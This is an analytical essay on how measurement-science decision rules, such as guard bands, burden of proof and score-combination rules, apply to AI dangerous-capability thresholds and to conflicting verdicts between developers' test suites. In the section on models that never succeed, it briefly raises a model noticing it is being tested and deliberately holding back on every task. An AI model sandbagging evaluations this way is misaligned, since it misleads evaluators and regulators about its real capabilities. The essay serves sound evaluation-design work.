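Metrologists, who study measurement, usually handle borderline results by refusing to give a firm verdict. Their main guidance is *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML, 2012). It warns that if a tester simply compares the measured value with the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% when the two are very close. Its remedy is a guard band, a margin between the limit that matters and the limit the tester applies to the measured value.

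*Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), ISO's standard for checking machined parts (ISO 14253-1), gives a rule for how wide the margin around a limit should be. By default, a tester may declare that a part meets or fails its specification only if that verdict has at least a 95% probability of being correct. If errors follow a normal curve, this means a margin of 1.65 standard errors on each side of the limit. Within these margins is the "uncertainty zone", where the tester can verify neither claim. Earlier editions used a margin of 2 standard errors, which raised production costs unnecessarily, according to the current text. ISO confirmed the standard unchanged in 2023, and the Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), has the same text.

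On the 50-task suite with 5% error limits, 23 or fewer successes means "below", 37 or more means "above", and anything from 24 to 36 is inconclusive. The normal approximation gives a slightly narrower inconclusive range. By that approximation, 1.65 standard errors is 11.4 percentage points, so the margins run from 48.6% to 71.4%, which would make 24 successes "below" and 36 "above". But a model exactly at the cut score gets 24 or fewer successes 5.7% of the time and 36 or more 5.4% of the time. Both rates are over the 5% limit, so each line has to move out by one task.

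| True success rate | Below | Inconclusive | Above | Two sittings give "below" and "above" | Two sittings give different results of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 84% | 16% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 34% | 66% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 45% |
| 0.60 | 3% | 94% | 3% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 0.70 | under 0.1% | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% | 44% |
| 0.80 | under 0.1% | 11% | 89% | under 0.1% | 20% |

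At a true rate of 0.60, the chance that one sitting gives "below" and the other "above" falls from 49% to about 0.2%, but only because about 94% of results there are inconclusive. At 0.50, two sittings now give different results 45% of the time (last column), up from 18% with the plain cut, because one sitting often gives "below" and the other "inconclusive". This disagreement is milder than "below" against "above", but how much milder depends on what happens to a model with an inconclusive result.

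The obvious next step after an inconclusive result is to test again. If a developer reruns the 50 tasks until it gets a firm "below" and discards the other results, a model at 0.60 has about a 27% chance of getting one within ten runs. Pooling the results avoids this problem. Over 200 tasks, the same 5% limits give "below" at 108 or fewer successes and "above" at 132 or more, so the inconclusive range shrinks from 48–72% of tasks to about 55–65%. The developer should fix the total number of tasks in advance, because stopping as soon as the pooled score looks good would bring back some of the problem.

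### Who bears the doubt

Safeguards are either on or off until a better test is available, so someone has to decide whether to apply them when a result is inconclusive.

Under the plain cut, which OIML also calls "shared risk", the two sides agree to accept whatever errors occur. OIML notes that they usually also require a minimum precision. For example, inspectors of measuring instruments have required the uncertainty to be no more than a third of the permitted error. A regulator could similarly set a minimum number of tasks, which would narrow the uncertain zone without adding a third verdict.

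Under ISO's standard, measurement uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying conformity or nonconformity". A supplier who wants to show that a part is good must treat a result in the uncertainty zone as a failure, while a customer who wants to show that the same part is bad must treat that result as a pass. The parties can agree otherwise in writing.

If the same rule applied to AI, a developer could declare its own model "below" only if it succeeded on 23 or fewer of 50 tasks, and would have to add safeguards at 24 or more. A regulator would need 37 or more successes to accuse the developer of missing a crossing. A model scoring 30 would therefore get safeguards, but nobody could punish the developer for having thought them unnecessary. This division seems fair, since the developer has the model and can most easily run more tests. With 200 tasks instead of 50, it could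 declare "below" at scores up to 54% instead of 46%.

If uncertain results always counted as "below", developers would benefit from weak tests. With five tasks and a threshold of 60% success, a model exactly at the threshold would solve all five about 7.8% of the time. Even a perfect score wouldn't meet the 5% limit for "above", so no result could show that a model had crossed the threshold. If uncertain results counted as "above" instead, the same suite would give "below" only when a model failed every task. A model with a 40% success rate would do that about 8% of the time, so its developer would have good reason to add tasks.

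OIML illustrates the opposite burden of proof with speeding tickets. If a radar has an uncertainty of 2%, the limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be 99.9% sure before they accuse a driver, they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. Few people would object, because one driver at 104 km/h does limited harm. The same rule would be hard to justify for an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic.

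The 2017 standard for testing laboratories acknowledges that no single decision rule suits every kind of test, according to Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules*. But OIML's definition of a decision rule requires it to be documented, and AI developers could easily copy that requirement.

### Unequal costs

The 5% limit is a convention, and the costs of the two errors give a reason to choose a different one. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, use a standard result from decision theory. In the terms of capability testing, a developer should declare "below" only if:

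chance that the model is really above ≤ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a missed crossing + cost of a false alarm)

If both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is one half, and the rule is roughly the plain cut. If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as the other error, the right-hand side is 1/20, so choosing the usual 5% limit amounts to accepting that ratio. The right-hand side falls to 1% at 99 times and 0.1% at 999 times.

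On the 50-task suite, these limits allow a "below" verdict at up to 23, 21 and 18 successes. People who disagree about costs by a factor of 50 would therefore set cutoffs only five tasks apart. This helps regulators, who will never have precise figures for the cost of a catastrophe. But the five tasks matter to developers, because a model with a true success rate of 0.40, well under the threshold, scores 23 or fewer 84% of the time and 18 or fewer only 34% of the time.

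The formula uses the probability that a model is above the threshold given its score, which depends on what people believed before the test. For example, a developer whose last model scored 10 might reasonably attribute a new model's score of 25 partly to luck. The calculation here ignores such beliefs, and ISO's standard deliberately excludes prior knowledge. Excluding it is probably wise when the party with the beliefs also pays for the safeguards, because that party has a financial interest in a below-threshold verdict.

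### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold. This was in effect a guard band on one side only, since an inconclusive result had the same consequence as one above the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had made this margin explicit, allowing the lighter safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

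On the 50-task suite, this rule turns safeguards on at 24 successes instead of 30. The effects on a model at the threshold and on one somewhat below it are:

| | Cut at 30 | Cut at 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 0.60 gets no safeguards | 44% | 3% |
| Model at 0.50 gets unnecessary safeguards | 10% | 66% |
| Two sittings conflict, model at 0.60 | 49% | 6% |
| Two sittings conflict, model at 0.50 | 18% | 45% |

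The true rate at which a model is equally likely to get either verdict has therefore moved down to about 0.47, where a wrong verdict means unneeded safeguards instead of missing ones. Every cut score leaves some rate at which this happens, but a developer can choose where that rate falls, and it makes sense to put it where a wrong verdict does little harm.

"Sufficiently far away" doesn't specify a distance. One developer might take it to mean 10 points below the threshold and another 20, and their verdicts would differ on every model that scored in between, even if their tests were identical. Regulators who want matching verdicts would need developers to use the same margin as well as the same cut score.

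The rule can also weaken the case for wider action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models clearly approached thresholds while Anthropic remained substantially unsure whether they had passed them, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had hoped the thresholds would create more consensus about AI risks, but this mostly did not happen. Its uncertainty was a weak argument for other companies to act. A developer can choose to pay for safeguards because it cannot rule out that its model has passed a threshold, but its competitors will want better evidence before they do the same.

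### When the model never succeeds

A score of zero looks as far from the threshold as a model can get, but it isn't if the threshold is a low success rate. A model with true success rate *r* fails all of *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sheet leaves plausible:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*

For 50 tasks this is about 6%. If attempts take little effort and an attacker can tell when one has worked, a 6% chance per attempt gives about a 71% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. A developer whose cut score was a 5% success rate would need 59 straight failures to declare "below" under the 5% limit, or 299 if the cut score was 1%.

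Anterola and colleagues proposed an extreme case, a yes-or-no cyber floor that a model reaches by completing a simulated attack even once. Any success rate above zero meets this floor, so no number of failures can verify that a model is below it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a safety test that finds no harmful answers should lower the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, then 520 prompts without a harmful answer cut its odds about fourteenfold. If it is 1 in 1,000, the same result cuts them by only 23%. If it is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer cannot halve them. Kaur suggests that for such rare harms the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

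All of this assumes that the trials are approximately independent. Fifty tasks built from three templates provide less information than fifty independent tasks. Kaur also points out that a model may notice it is being tested and decide once to hold back on every task. Its fifty failures would then provide no more information than that one decision.

### Which tasks help most

Adding tasks is expensive, and some tasks are many times more informative than others. Item response theory shows which ones. In the version without guessing, *P* is the chance that a model solves a task, and *a* is how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones.

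A task is informative if a small change in ability changes *P* a lot compared with the luck in the result. The slope of the curve is 1.7*a* × *P*(1 − *P*), and the variance of a single result is *P*(1 − *P*). Information is the slope squared divided by the variance:

information = (1.7*a*)² × *P*(1 − *P*)

A task gives the most information when *P*, the model's chance of solving it, is one half, which happens when the task's difficulty equals the model's ability. To judge a model near the threshold, a developer therefore wants tasks that a model exactly at the threshold solves about half the time. A task that such a model solves 90% of the time gives only about a third as much information, and one it solves 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth. Very hard tasks give as little information as very easy ones.

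Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about failed attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one, a single failure is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. If it succeeds 90% of the time on both, a failure is no evidence either way. These success rates are hypothetical.

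Anthropic calls biological risk a "zone of ambiguity", where its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily. These tests have become too easy, so running more of them would add almost no information. Harder tests, such as trials with people, are more informative, but they take longer and produce fewer data points, so they are the hardest to repeat.

Tasks of the right difficulty are hard to find. OIML describes a laboratory that tests animals for the steroid nandrolone, where a concentration above 2.00 micrograms per litre is suspicious. The laboratory spiked ten clean samples with a known amount of the steroid, close to that limit, and measured how much its readings varied. It then set its alarm at 2.37 micrograms per litre. AI testers have no equivalent of the spiked sample, because nobody can supply a model known to be exactly at a threshold that a policy describes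 in words.

Testers also can't put every task at the threshold, since they need warning before a model gets there. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this trade-off in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place dangers on one scale of severity and assume that a model always fails tests for dangers beyond its ability, so false alarms cannot happen. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k*, the chance that testers have detected a crossing by the time the model is a distance *d* past the threshold is 1 − e^(−*kd*). That is zero at the moment of crossing, 63% when *d* is 1/*k*, and 95% when *d* is about 3/*k*. The lag shrinks only if testers build tests beyond the threshold before any model reaches it. Bova and colleagues advise balancing those against tests near the current frontier. Their analysis uses no data, and real tests do produce false alarms, but it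 suggests that a suite built only around today's models will detect a crossing late.

### Why frontier models end up there

OIML notes that the risk of a wrong decision depends on the items being measured as well as the measuring device. A factory that rarely makes a part near the size limit will rarely misjudge one. Developers of frontier models are more likely to have a model near a threshold, and therefore to misjudge it, because each new model is usually somewhat more capable than the last and closer to the thresholds.

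Suppose a developer's models gain 5 percentage points per release on the 50-task suite. "Inconclusive" is the most likely result for true rates between about 0.47 and 0.73, so about five releases in a row would fall in that range. With 200 tasks, the range would be narrower and about two releases would fall in it. A bigger jump in capability could skip the range, and a plateau could keep the developer's models inside it.

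Developers may also have a financial incentive to keep models near the threshold. Jiang and Yang note that manufacturers may run processes close to an approval limit because higher quality costs more. An AI developer has a similar reason to release a model that scores just below the threshold if scoring above it would require expensive safeguards.

Anthropic appears to be passing through this zone. Its biology trials came close to their twofold threshold without reaching it, and the November 2026 estimate put the pace of AI research at 1.88 times normal, against a threshold of 2. A direct comparison with the threshold gives a verdict of "below". But the interval around the estimate was so wide that ISO's default rule would require about 1.72 or less for that verdict, so the result is inconclusive. Because Anthropic was the party claiming to be below the threshold, the doubt would have counted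 against it.

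## How likely are two developers' suites to classify the same model differently?

Two different suites can be almost certain to give the same model conflicting verdicts, whereas two runs of the same suite that differ only by luck have at most a 50% chance of conflicting.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% on suite A and 50% on suite B. Each suite has 50 tasks and a cut score of 30. The model's chance of reaching the cut score is 0.952 on A (call it *pA*) and 0.101 on B (*pB*). The verdicts conflict if the model reaches the cut score on one suite and misses it on the other:

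*pA*(1 − *pB*) + *pB*(1 − *pA*) = 0.952 × 0.899 + 0.101 × 0.048 = 0.86

If both developers use 20 tasks, with a cut score of 12, the chance that their verdicts conflict is about 69%. With 200 tasks and a cut score of 120, it is 99.6%. The chance rises because more tasks make each suite's verdict more consistent, and the two suites tend to give this model opposite verdicts.

If *pA* and *pB* are equal, the formula reduces to 2*p*(1 − *p*). If *pA* is one half, as it is for a model right at that suite's cut score, the chance of conflicting verdicts is one half whatever *pB* is, even if the other suite makes no errors. The formula assumes that random errors on the two suites are independent, which is reasonable when the developers run their tests separately.

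### What more tasks can fix

Two suites can give conflicting verdicts on a model because of random error, because of cut mismatch, or because they measure partly different abilities.

Random error, the luck in a particular run, can be large when attempts are few. According to Anterola and colleagues, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated attack, TLO, in 3 of 10 attempts in one report and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. A model with a true rate of 45% would get 3 or fewer about 27% of the time and 6 or more about 26% of the time, so luck could explain the whole difference. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that the model completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, but Anterola and colleagues cite the same card and give 2 of 10. With a cut score of 20%, even those two figures would lead to different verdicts.

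Adding tasks or attempts shrinks random error. It doesn't shrink cut mismatch or a difference in the abilities that the suites measure, because these affect true scores, and more tasks only bring the measured score closer to the true one. (A developer could add tasks of a new kind and bring its suite closer to a competitor's, but that changes what the suite measures.)

Two suites can also disagree because developers elicit capabilities differently. If one developer's weaker prompts and tools lower every model's score by about the same amount, the effect is the same as raising that developer's cut score. If they lower some models' scores much more than others', the two suites rank models differently. On TLO, Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Two developers could therefore use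 the same tasks and cut score but different token budgets, and disagree about the same model no matter how many attempts they ran.

### When only the cut scores differ

Two suites that rank all models in the same order and have no random error can still classify a model differently if their cut scores differ. Suppose the models' capabilities follow a normal distribution, and one suite's cut score is at the median while the other's is half a standard deviation higher. Half of the models lie below the median and 69% lie below the higher cut score, so the 19% in between are above the threshold on one suite and below it on the other.

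All of these conflicts go in the same direction. If the disputed models were nearly always "above" at company A and "below" at company B, a regulator would have good reason to suspect that the two companies' cutoffs don't match, since chance alone would produce conflicts in both directions.

Two suites with identical tasks can still classify a model differently if they mark answers differently. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, gives each answer a coverage score between 0 and 1 and normally counts a task as passed at 0.75. Lowering this to 0.50 barely changed the ranking of 20 models (rank correlation 0.965), but it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate from 40.2% to 55.8%. If the threshold were a 50% pass rate, Haiku would be below it under the strict rule and above it under the loose one. Muse Spark, which passed 82.2% of tasks under the strict rule and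 89.6% under the loose one, would be above it under both.

Developers' cyber tests contain similar choices, although this benchmark does not test dangerous capabilities. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds in 10% of trials would pass about 81% of the time, but it would almost never pass if the rule required success in half the trials.

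### When the suites measure different abilities

Now suppose that both cut scores are at the median, so there is no cut mismatch, and that random error is still zero. The suites measure related but different abilities, and the models' true scores on A and B have a correlation of *r*. If the two sets of scores together follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-dimensional bell curve), the share of models with conflicting verdicts is:

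arccos(*r*) / π

Arccos(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is *r*. The formula can be derived by plotting each model as a point on a map. The point's distance east of the centre is the model's ability on suite A, and its distance north is whatever suite B measures that A does not, both in standard deviations. The points are then equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Models east of the centre are above the cut score on A. Suite B measures ability along a line at an angle of arccos(*r*) to east, so its boundary between "above" and "below" is rotated from A's by the same angle. The models with conflicting verdicts lie in the two wedges between the boundaries. Each wedge has an angle of arccos(*r*), so together they take up 2 arccos(*r*) of the 2π radians in a full circle.

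| Correlation between true scores | Models with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 33% |

Two suites with a correlation of 0.9 still give conflicting verdicts on one model in seven. When the correlation is close to 1, the share of conflicts shrinks with the square root of the correlation's distance from 1, so halving the share requires cutting that distance to a quarter. For example, two suites with a correlation of 0.95 would have to reach about 0.9875 to reduce conflicts from 10% of models to 5%.

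Two criteria for dangerous capability gave different results in a single study at Amazon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people without expertise planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). One group had a search engine, another had the model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The first criterion was whether the instructions were as good as those of a teacher with a PhD in the field, and the model's help sometimes reached that level across the four domains. The second was whether people with the model wrote materially better plans than people with public tools, and the study confirmed this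 only for radiological weapons. Two developers who each used a different one of these criteria could easily disagree about the other three domains.

The biology results for GPT-5.5 are also mixed. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological hazards, reported that a pre-release version exceeded all expert human scores on its knowledge tests. On tests where the model had to carry out tasks, SecureBio called the results strong but less conclusive, partly because the model often refused. In one test from OpenAI's suite, the model had to pick out the one protein in a set of five that binds to a target, and OpenAI set 50% correct as the level for concern. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, down from the previous model's 3.46%. It also beat an ordinary DNA-design program in only about 14% of contests, below the threshold of 80%.

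A suite of knowledge questions and a suite of design problems would therefore have given opposite verdicts on GPT-5.5 with any reasonable cut scores. One model is not enough to estimate the correlation between the two kinds of test, but this result suggests that a correlation of 0.95 or more is optimistic for suites that mix them in different proportions.

### Adding random error

Random error lowers the correlation that testers observe:

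observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation is 0.95 and the reliabilities are 0.85 and 0.90, the observed correlation is 0.95 × √0.765, or 0.83. The arccos formula then gives conflicting verdicts for 19% of models, compared with 10% at a correlation of 0.95.

The same example shows that the causes don't simply add up. The last row also raises suite B's cut score by half a standard deviation of the true scores.

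| What differs between the suites | Models with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|
| Different abilities only | 10% |
| Random error only | 16% |
| Cut mismatch only | 19% |
| Different abilities and random error | 19% |
| All three | 24% |

Removing just one cause might therefore reduce conflicts less than a developer hopes. With all three present, removing both the random error and the difference in abilities would cut conflicts only from 24% to 19%. In the last row, about 21% of models are above the threshold only on suite A, and under 3% are above it only on suite B.

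Adding tasks to both suites would make conflicting classifications less common. The Spearman-Brown formula from psychometrics gives the reliability of a test *k* times as long as *k* × reliability / (1 + (*k* − 1) × reliability). Quadrupling both suites would raise their reliabilities from 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.96 and 0.97. With the cut scores at the median, the share of conflicts would fall from 19% to 13%. No number of added tasks could bring it below 10%, because the two suites measure different abilities.

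### When most models are far below both cut scores

So far, at least one cut score has been at the median, where it produces the most conflicting verdicts. Dangerous capability thresholds are usually well above what the typical model can do, so the table keeps the observed correlation of 0.83 and raises both cut scores together.

| Position of both cut scores | Models above each cut score | Overall agreement | Kappa | Of models above on A, share below on B |
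|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 81% | 0.62 | 19% |
| 1 standard deviation above the mean | 16% | 89% | 0.58 | 35% |
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 2.3% | 97.6% | 0.46 | 53% |

The suites and their errors are the same in every row. Agreement rises and kappa falls for the same reason they do on an exam whose cut score is far from the average. The above-threshold verdict, which matters most to a regulator, becomes less repeatable. In the last row, more than half of the models above the threshold on A are below it on B.

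If company B ran no tests and classified every model as below the threshold, it would agree with suite A on 97.7% of models, slightly more often than its real suite does.

Two suites with different cut scores can also disagree on most of the models that either one puts above its threshold, even if they agree on nearly all models overall. If scores are normally distributed and the suites rank models identically with no random error, but their cut scores are 2 and 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, only 1.7% of models get conflicting verdicts. Those models make up 73% of the ones above the lower cut score.

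Two cyber suites can have a high agreement rate today simply because the comparison includes many models far below the threshold. In the TLO results that Anterola and colleagues list, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex never completed the attack, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did. Suppose a regulator compared two cyber suites on these six models and 30 older ones. Both suites would almost certainly put all the older models below the threshold, so the agreement rate would be at least about 83% even if the suites disagreed on all six newer models. Only the agreement on models near the threshold is very informative, and there are so few of them that the estimate would be uncertain.

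### Why developers choose different cut scores

Developers could remove cut mismatch by choosing cut scores that mark the same level of capability. In practice, their choices depend on which attackers they have in mind, which human performance they compare with, and how much uncertainty they accept.

Amazon and Anthropic also differ in the attacker they assume. For the biology part of the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Anthropic's example attacker for its lower threshold already has a science or engineering degree, so a biology graduate would fit Anthropic's example but be too expert for Amazon's study. It isn't obvious which choice makes the threshold easier to reach. A graduate needs less help to succeed, so a weaker model might be enough, but a graduate also does better without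 the model, so the measured uplift may be smaller.

Even developers who agree about the attacker's background can disagree about how many such attackers the model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's policy, points out that the High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If novices' need for help follows a normal distribution, enabling half of them would take 3.7 standard deviations more help than enabling 0.01%.

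OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model compared several models with two human baselines on one multiple-choice biology test. The median expert scored 57%, and a consensus of experts scored 80%. Every model beat the median expert, and none beat the consensus. Two developers with the same scores could therefore have reached opposite verdicts on every model if one had used the median expert as its threshold and the other had used the consensus.

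Experts score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about practical laboratory problems. In the approximate scores that Anterola and colleagues collected, GPT-4o already had 30% in August 2024, GPT-5 had 41% in 2025, and GPT-5.5 had 52% in April 2026. If one developer had set its cut score at the expert average and another at 50% correct, their dates for the first model to cross it would be at least 20 months apart.

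OpenAI chose a 50% cut score on its protein test because biological projects have many steps and errors compound. This is a sensible reason for a high cut score, but it doesn't really support 50% in particular. A ten-step project with a 50% chance of success at each step would succeed about 0.1% of the time, and with a 90% chance at each step it would succeed about 35% of the time. Another developer could accept the same argument and choose 80% or 90%.

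The tools the comparison group can use also affect the result. The Amazon study gave its comparison group a search engine, while OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Suppose people with the model score 50% on a task, people with a search engine score 30%, and people with only older tools score 24%. The uplift is 1.7 times against the search engine and 2.1 times against the older tools, so the model would cross a twofold threshold only in the second comparison.

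Two reviews of safety policies advise developers to build in a margin of safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends this because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, and Raman and colleagues recommend it because risk estimates are uncertain.

On the 50-task suite, one developer might declare a model "above" at 30 successes and another at 24, the lowest score that is inconclusive under a 5% guard band. If models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these cut scores are 0.8 standard deviations apart, and about 29% of models lie between them when one cut score is at the median. On a 200-task suite, the cut scores would be 120 and 109, and the share would fall to about 14%. Adding tasks therefore reduces the mismatch caused by statistical caution, but not the mismatch caused by a fixed margin, such as 10 percentage points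 below the threshold.

Developers don't seem to treat doubt consistently. When in doubt about Astra, OpenAI treated it as above the threshold and tightened its controls, whereas in September 2026 Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its upper biological threshold. The hazards were different, and Anthropic may have been much more confident than OpenAI, but neither statement gives a probability that would let outsiders compare their confidence.

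In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. That November, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro as not having reached uplift level 1. Anterola and colleagues consider the two thresholds close in meaning, but only Google DeepMind's requires additional expected harm. OpenAI also chose safeguards when it was unsure. Because the two verdicts concern different models, they don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have been above the threshold under OpenAI's approach, or GPT-5 below it under Google DeepMind's.

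The same threshold can also be read in two ways. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that its upper biological threshold, taken "at face value", already applied to that model and to many others. Anthropic rejected this "very literal reading" because it did not match the risk the policy was meant to cover, and declared the model below the threshold. This was probably the right call, and Anthropic rewrote the threshold the following month. But another company with the same policy could have read the original wording literally and declared the model above the threshold.

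### Are the models normally distributed?

Lee calls the assumption that scores on two test forms follow a bivariate normal distribution "somewhat untenable", and his multinomial method avoids it. He also notes that the shape of the score distribution strongly affects how consistency changes as the cut score moves.

Skewed scores don't necessarily invalidate the arccos formula. If suite B compresses the strong models' scores near the top of its range, the models stay in the same order, so verdicts at a median threshold don't change. The formula still works as long as the two suites' scores could be rescaled, without reordering the models, to follow a bivariate normal distribution. In that case, *r* must be the correlation between the rescaled scores.

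The 19% for cut mismatch is more fragile, because it depends on how many models lie between the cut scores. If capabilities were spread evenly over a range, 14% of models would lie within half a standard deviation above the median. If most models were weak and a few were very strong, as in an exponential distribution, 20% would lie within half a standard deviation above the median and 32% within half a standard deviation below it. If old models clustered far below the cut scores and new ones far above, there might be no models in between and so no conflicts.

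The rate of conflicting verdicts can also vary widely at the same correlation. Suppose the threshold is at the median, 95% of models have identical true scores on both suites, and the other 5% have unrelated scores. The correlation is 0.95, but only half of the unrelated 5% get conflicting verdicts, which is 2.5% of all models instead of the 10% expected under a bivariate normal distribution. In a contrived opposite case, the suites agree perfectly except on the models closest to the median, which they rank in reverse. About 36% of models can then get conflicting verdicts with the correlation still at 0.95. The bivariate normal figure is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known, but a developer with real results from both suites should count the conflicts directly.

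### Which models to count

The calculations also assume that the models are a random sample from a population, which is harder to defend than the assumption of a normal curve. The result depends on how many old models the tester chooses to include, as a test's reliability does.

Which models are included can change the answer greatly. Suppose two cut scores mark levels 5 points apart, with one at the group's median. If the group includes many old models and its true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap is a quarter of a standard deviation and 10% of models fall inside it. If the group contains only this year's strongest models, with a standard deviation of 3 points, 45% fall inside it.

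Correlations between suites shift in the same way. Two suites might have a true correlation of 0.95 in the wide group because old models score badly on both and new ones score well on both. Models in the narrow group differ much less in general ability, but the differences between the suites are as large as before. With the same standard deviations of 20 and 3, the correlation drops to about 0.42. If the threshold is at the median, the share of models with conflicting verdicts rises from 10% to 36%.

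It may be better to treat one developer's models as a sequence of releases than as a population. If each release gains about 5 points and the two suites' cut scores mark levels 12 points apart, two or three releases in a row will be above the threshold on one suite and below it on the other. A regulator would see this disagreement end when the models pass the higher cut score, perhaps a year after they passed the lower one. If the developer relied on the suite with the higher cut score, the models would have had no safeguards during that time.

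## What happens when many test results and expert judgement are combined into one verdict?

Developers rarely rely on one test for a hazard, so they have to combine several results into one verdict. Two developers who do this differently can reach opposite verdicts from identical results.

### Any, all, most or the total

Under an "any" rule, a model is above the threshold if it reaches the cut score on at least one test. An "all" rule requires it to reach the cut score on every test, and a "majority" rule on more than half. A developer can also add up the scores, perhaps with weights, and compare the total with a single cut score. A strong result on one test can then make up for a weak result on another.

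Suppose a model has an even chance of reaching the cut score on each of three independent tests. It misses all three with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so if reaching the cut score on any one test is enough, the model is judged above the threshold 87.5% of the time. This falls to 50% if the rule requires a majority of the tests and 12.5% if it requires all three.

If two developers each run three such tests and both use the "any" rule, their verdicts conflict 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 22% of the time. If one uses the "any" rule and the other uses the "all" rule, their verdicts conflict 0.875² + 0.125² = 78% of the time. Most of these conflicts come from the different rules rather than chance. Even if both developers looked at the same three results, they would disagree 75% of the time, whenever the model reached the cut score on one or two tests.

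Real test results are not independent. Weak tools or a prompt that triggers refusals can lower a model's scores on all three tests at once. If the errors follow a multivariate normal distribution and each pair of tests has correlation *ρ*, the chance of reaching all three cut scores is 1/8 + 3 arcsin(*ρ*) / 4π. The conflicts then become:

| Correlation between tests | Both use "any", separate results | "Any" against "all", separate results | "Any" against "all", same results |
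|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 78% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 52% | 22% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

As the correlation between the three tests rises, they behave more like a single test, and the choice of rule matters less. But two developers who both use "any" then disagree more often. Their disagreement rate was as low as 22% only because "any" had already pushed this borderline model towards "above". Under "any", weaker models become the borderline cases. For example, a model with a 21% chance of reaching the cut score on each of three independent tests has about an even chance of reaching at least one.

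The number of tests therefore matters as much as the rule. A model with a 10% chance of reaching the cut score on each test is "above" under the "any" rule 27% of the time with three tests and 65% of the time with ten. If one developer used "any" with three tests and another used it with ten, their verdicts on this model would conflict 57% of the time. Adding tests under "any" effectively lowers the threshold, and adding them under "all" raises it. A model with a 90% chance of reaching each cut score would reach all ten only 35% of the time.

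The next table assumes three independent tests, each with 50 tasks and a cut score of 30, and a model with the same true success rate on all three. The total rule requires 90 successes out of 150.

| True success rate | Any | Majority | All | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 27% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.60 | 92% | 59% | 18% | 54% |
| 0.70 | over 99.9% | 99% | 86% | 99.7% |

The total number of successes best separates a model with a true success rate of 0.50 from one at 0.70, because it uses the result of every task instead of three pass-or-fail results. But it can miss a model that is strong on only one test. A model with true success rates of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on the three tests averages 85 successes and usually stays below the cut score, which is a problem if the ability measured by the first test is dangerous by itself.

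### What exam boards have learned

*A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions* (Douglas, 2007) presents a way to measure decision consistency under any of these rules. The method fits a statistical model to examinees' scores, simulates other scores the same people might have got, and applies the rule to each set. It then counts how often two simulated verdicts match, and how often a simulated verdict matches the one from true scores. In the simulations, adding up the scores worked well in almost all conditions, while the "all" and "any" rules often gave opposite results. Including more tests helped or hurt depending on the rule. *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores* (Douglas and Mislevy, 2010) applied the method to people taking the GED, an American high-school equivalency exam, and found that the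 way scores are combined can greatly affect accuracy.

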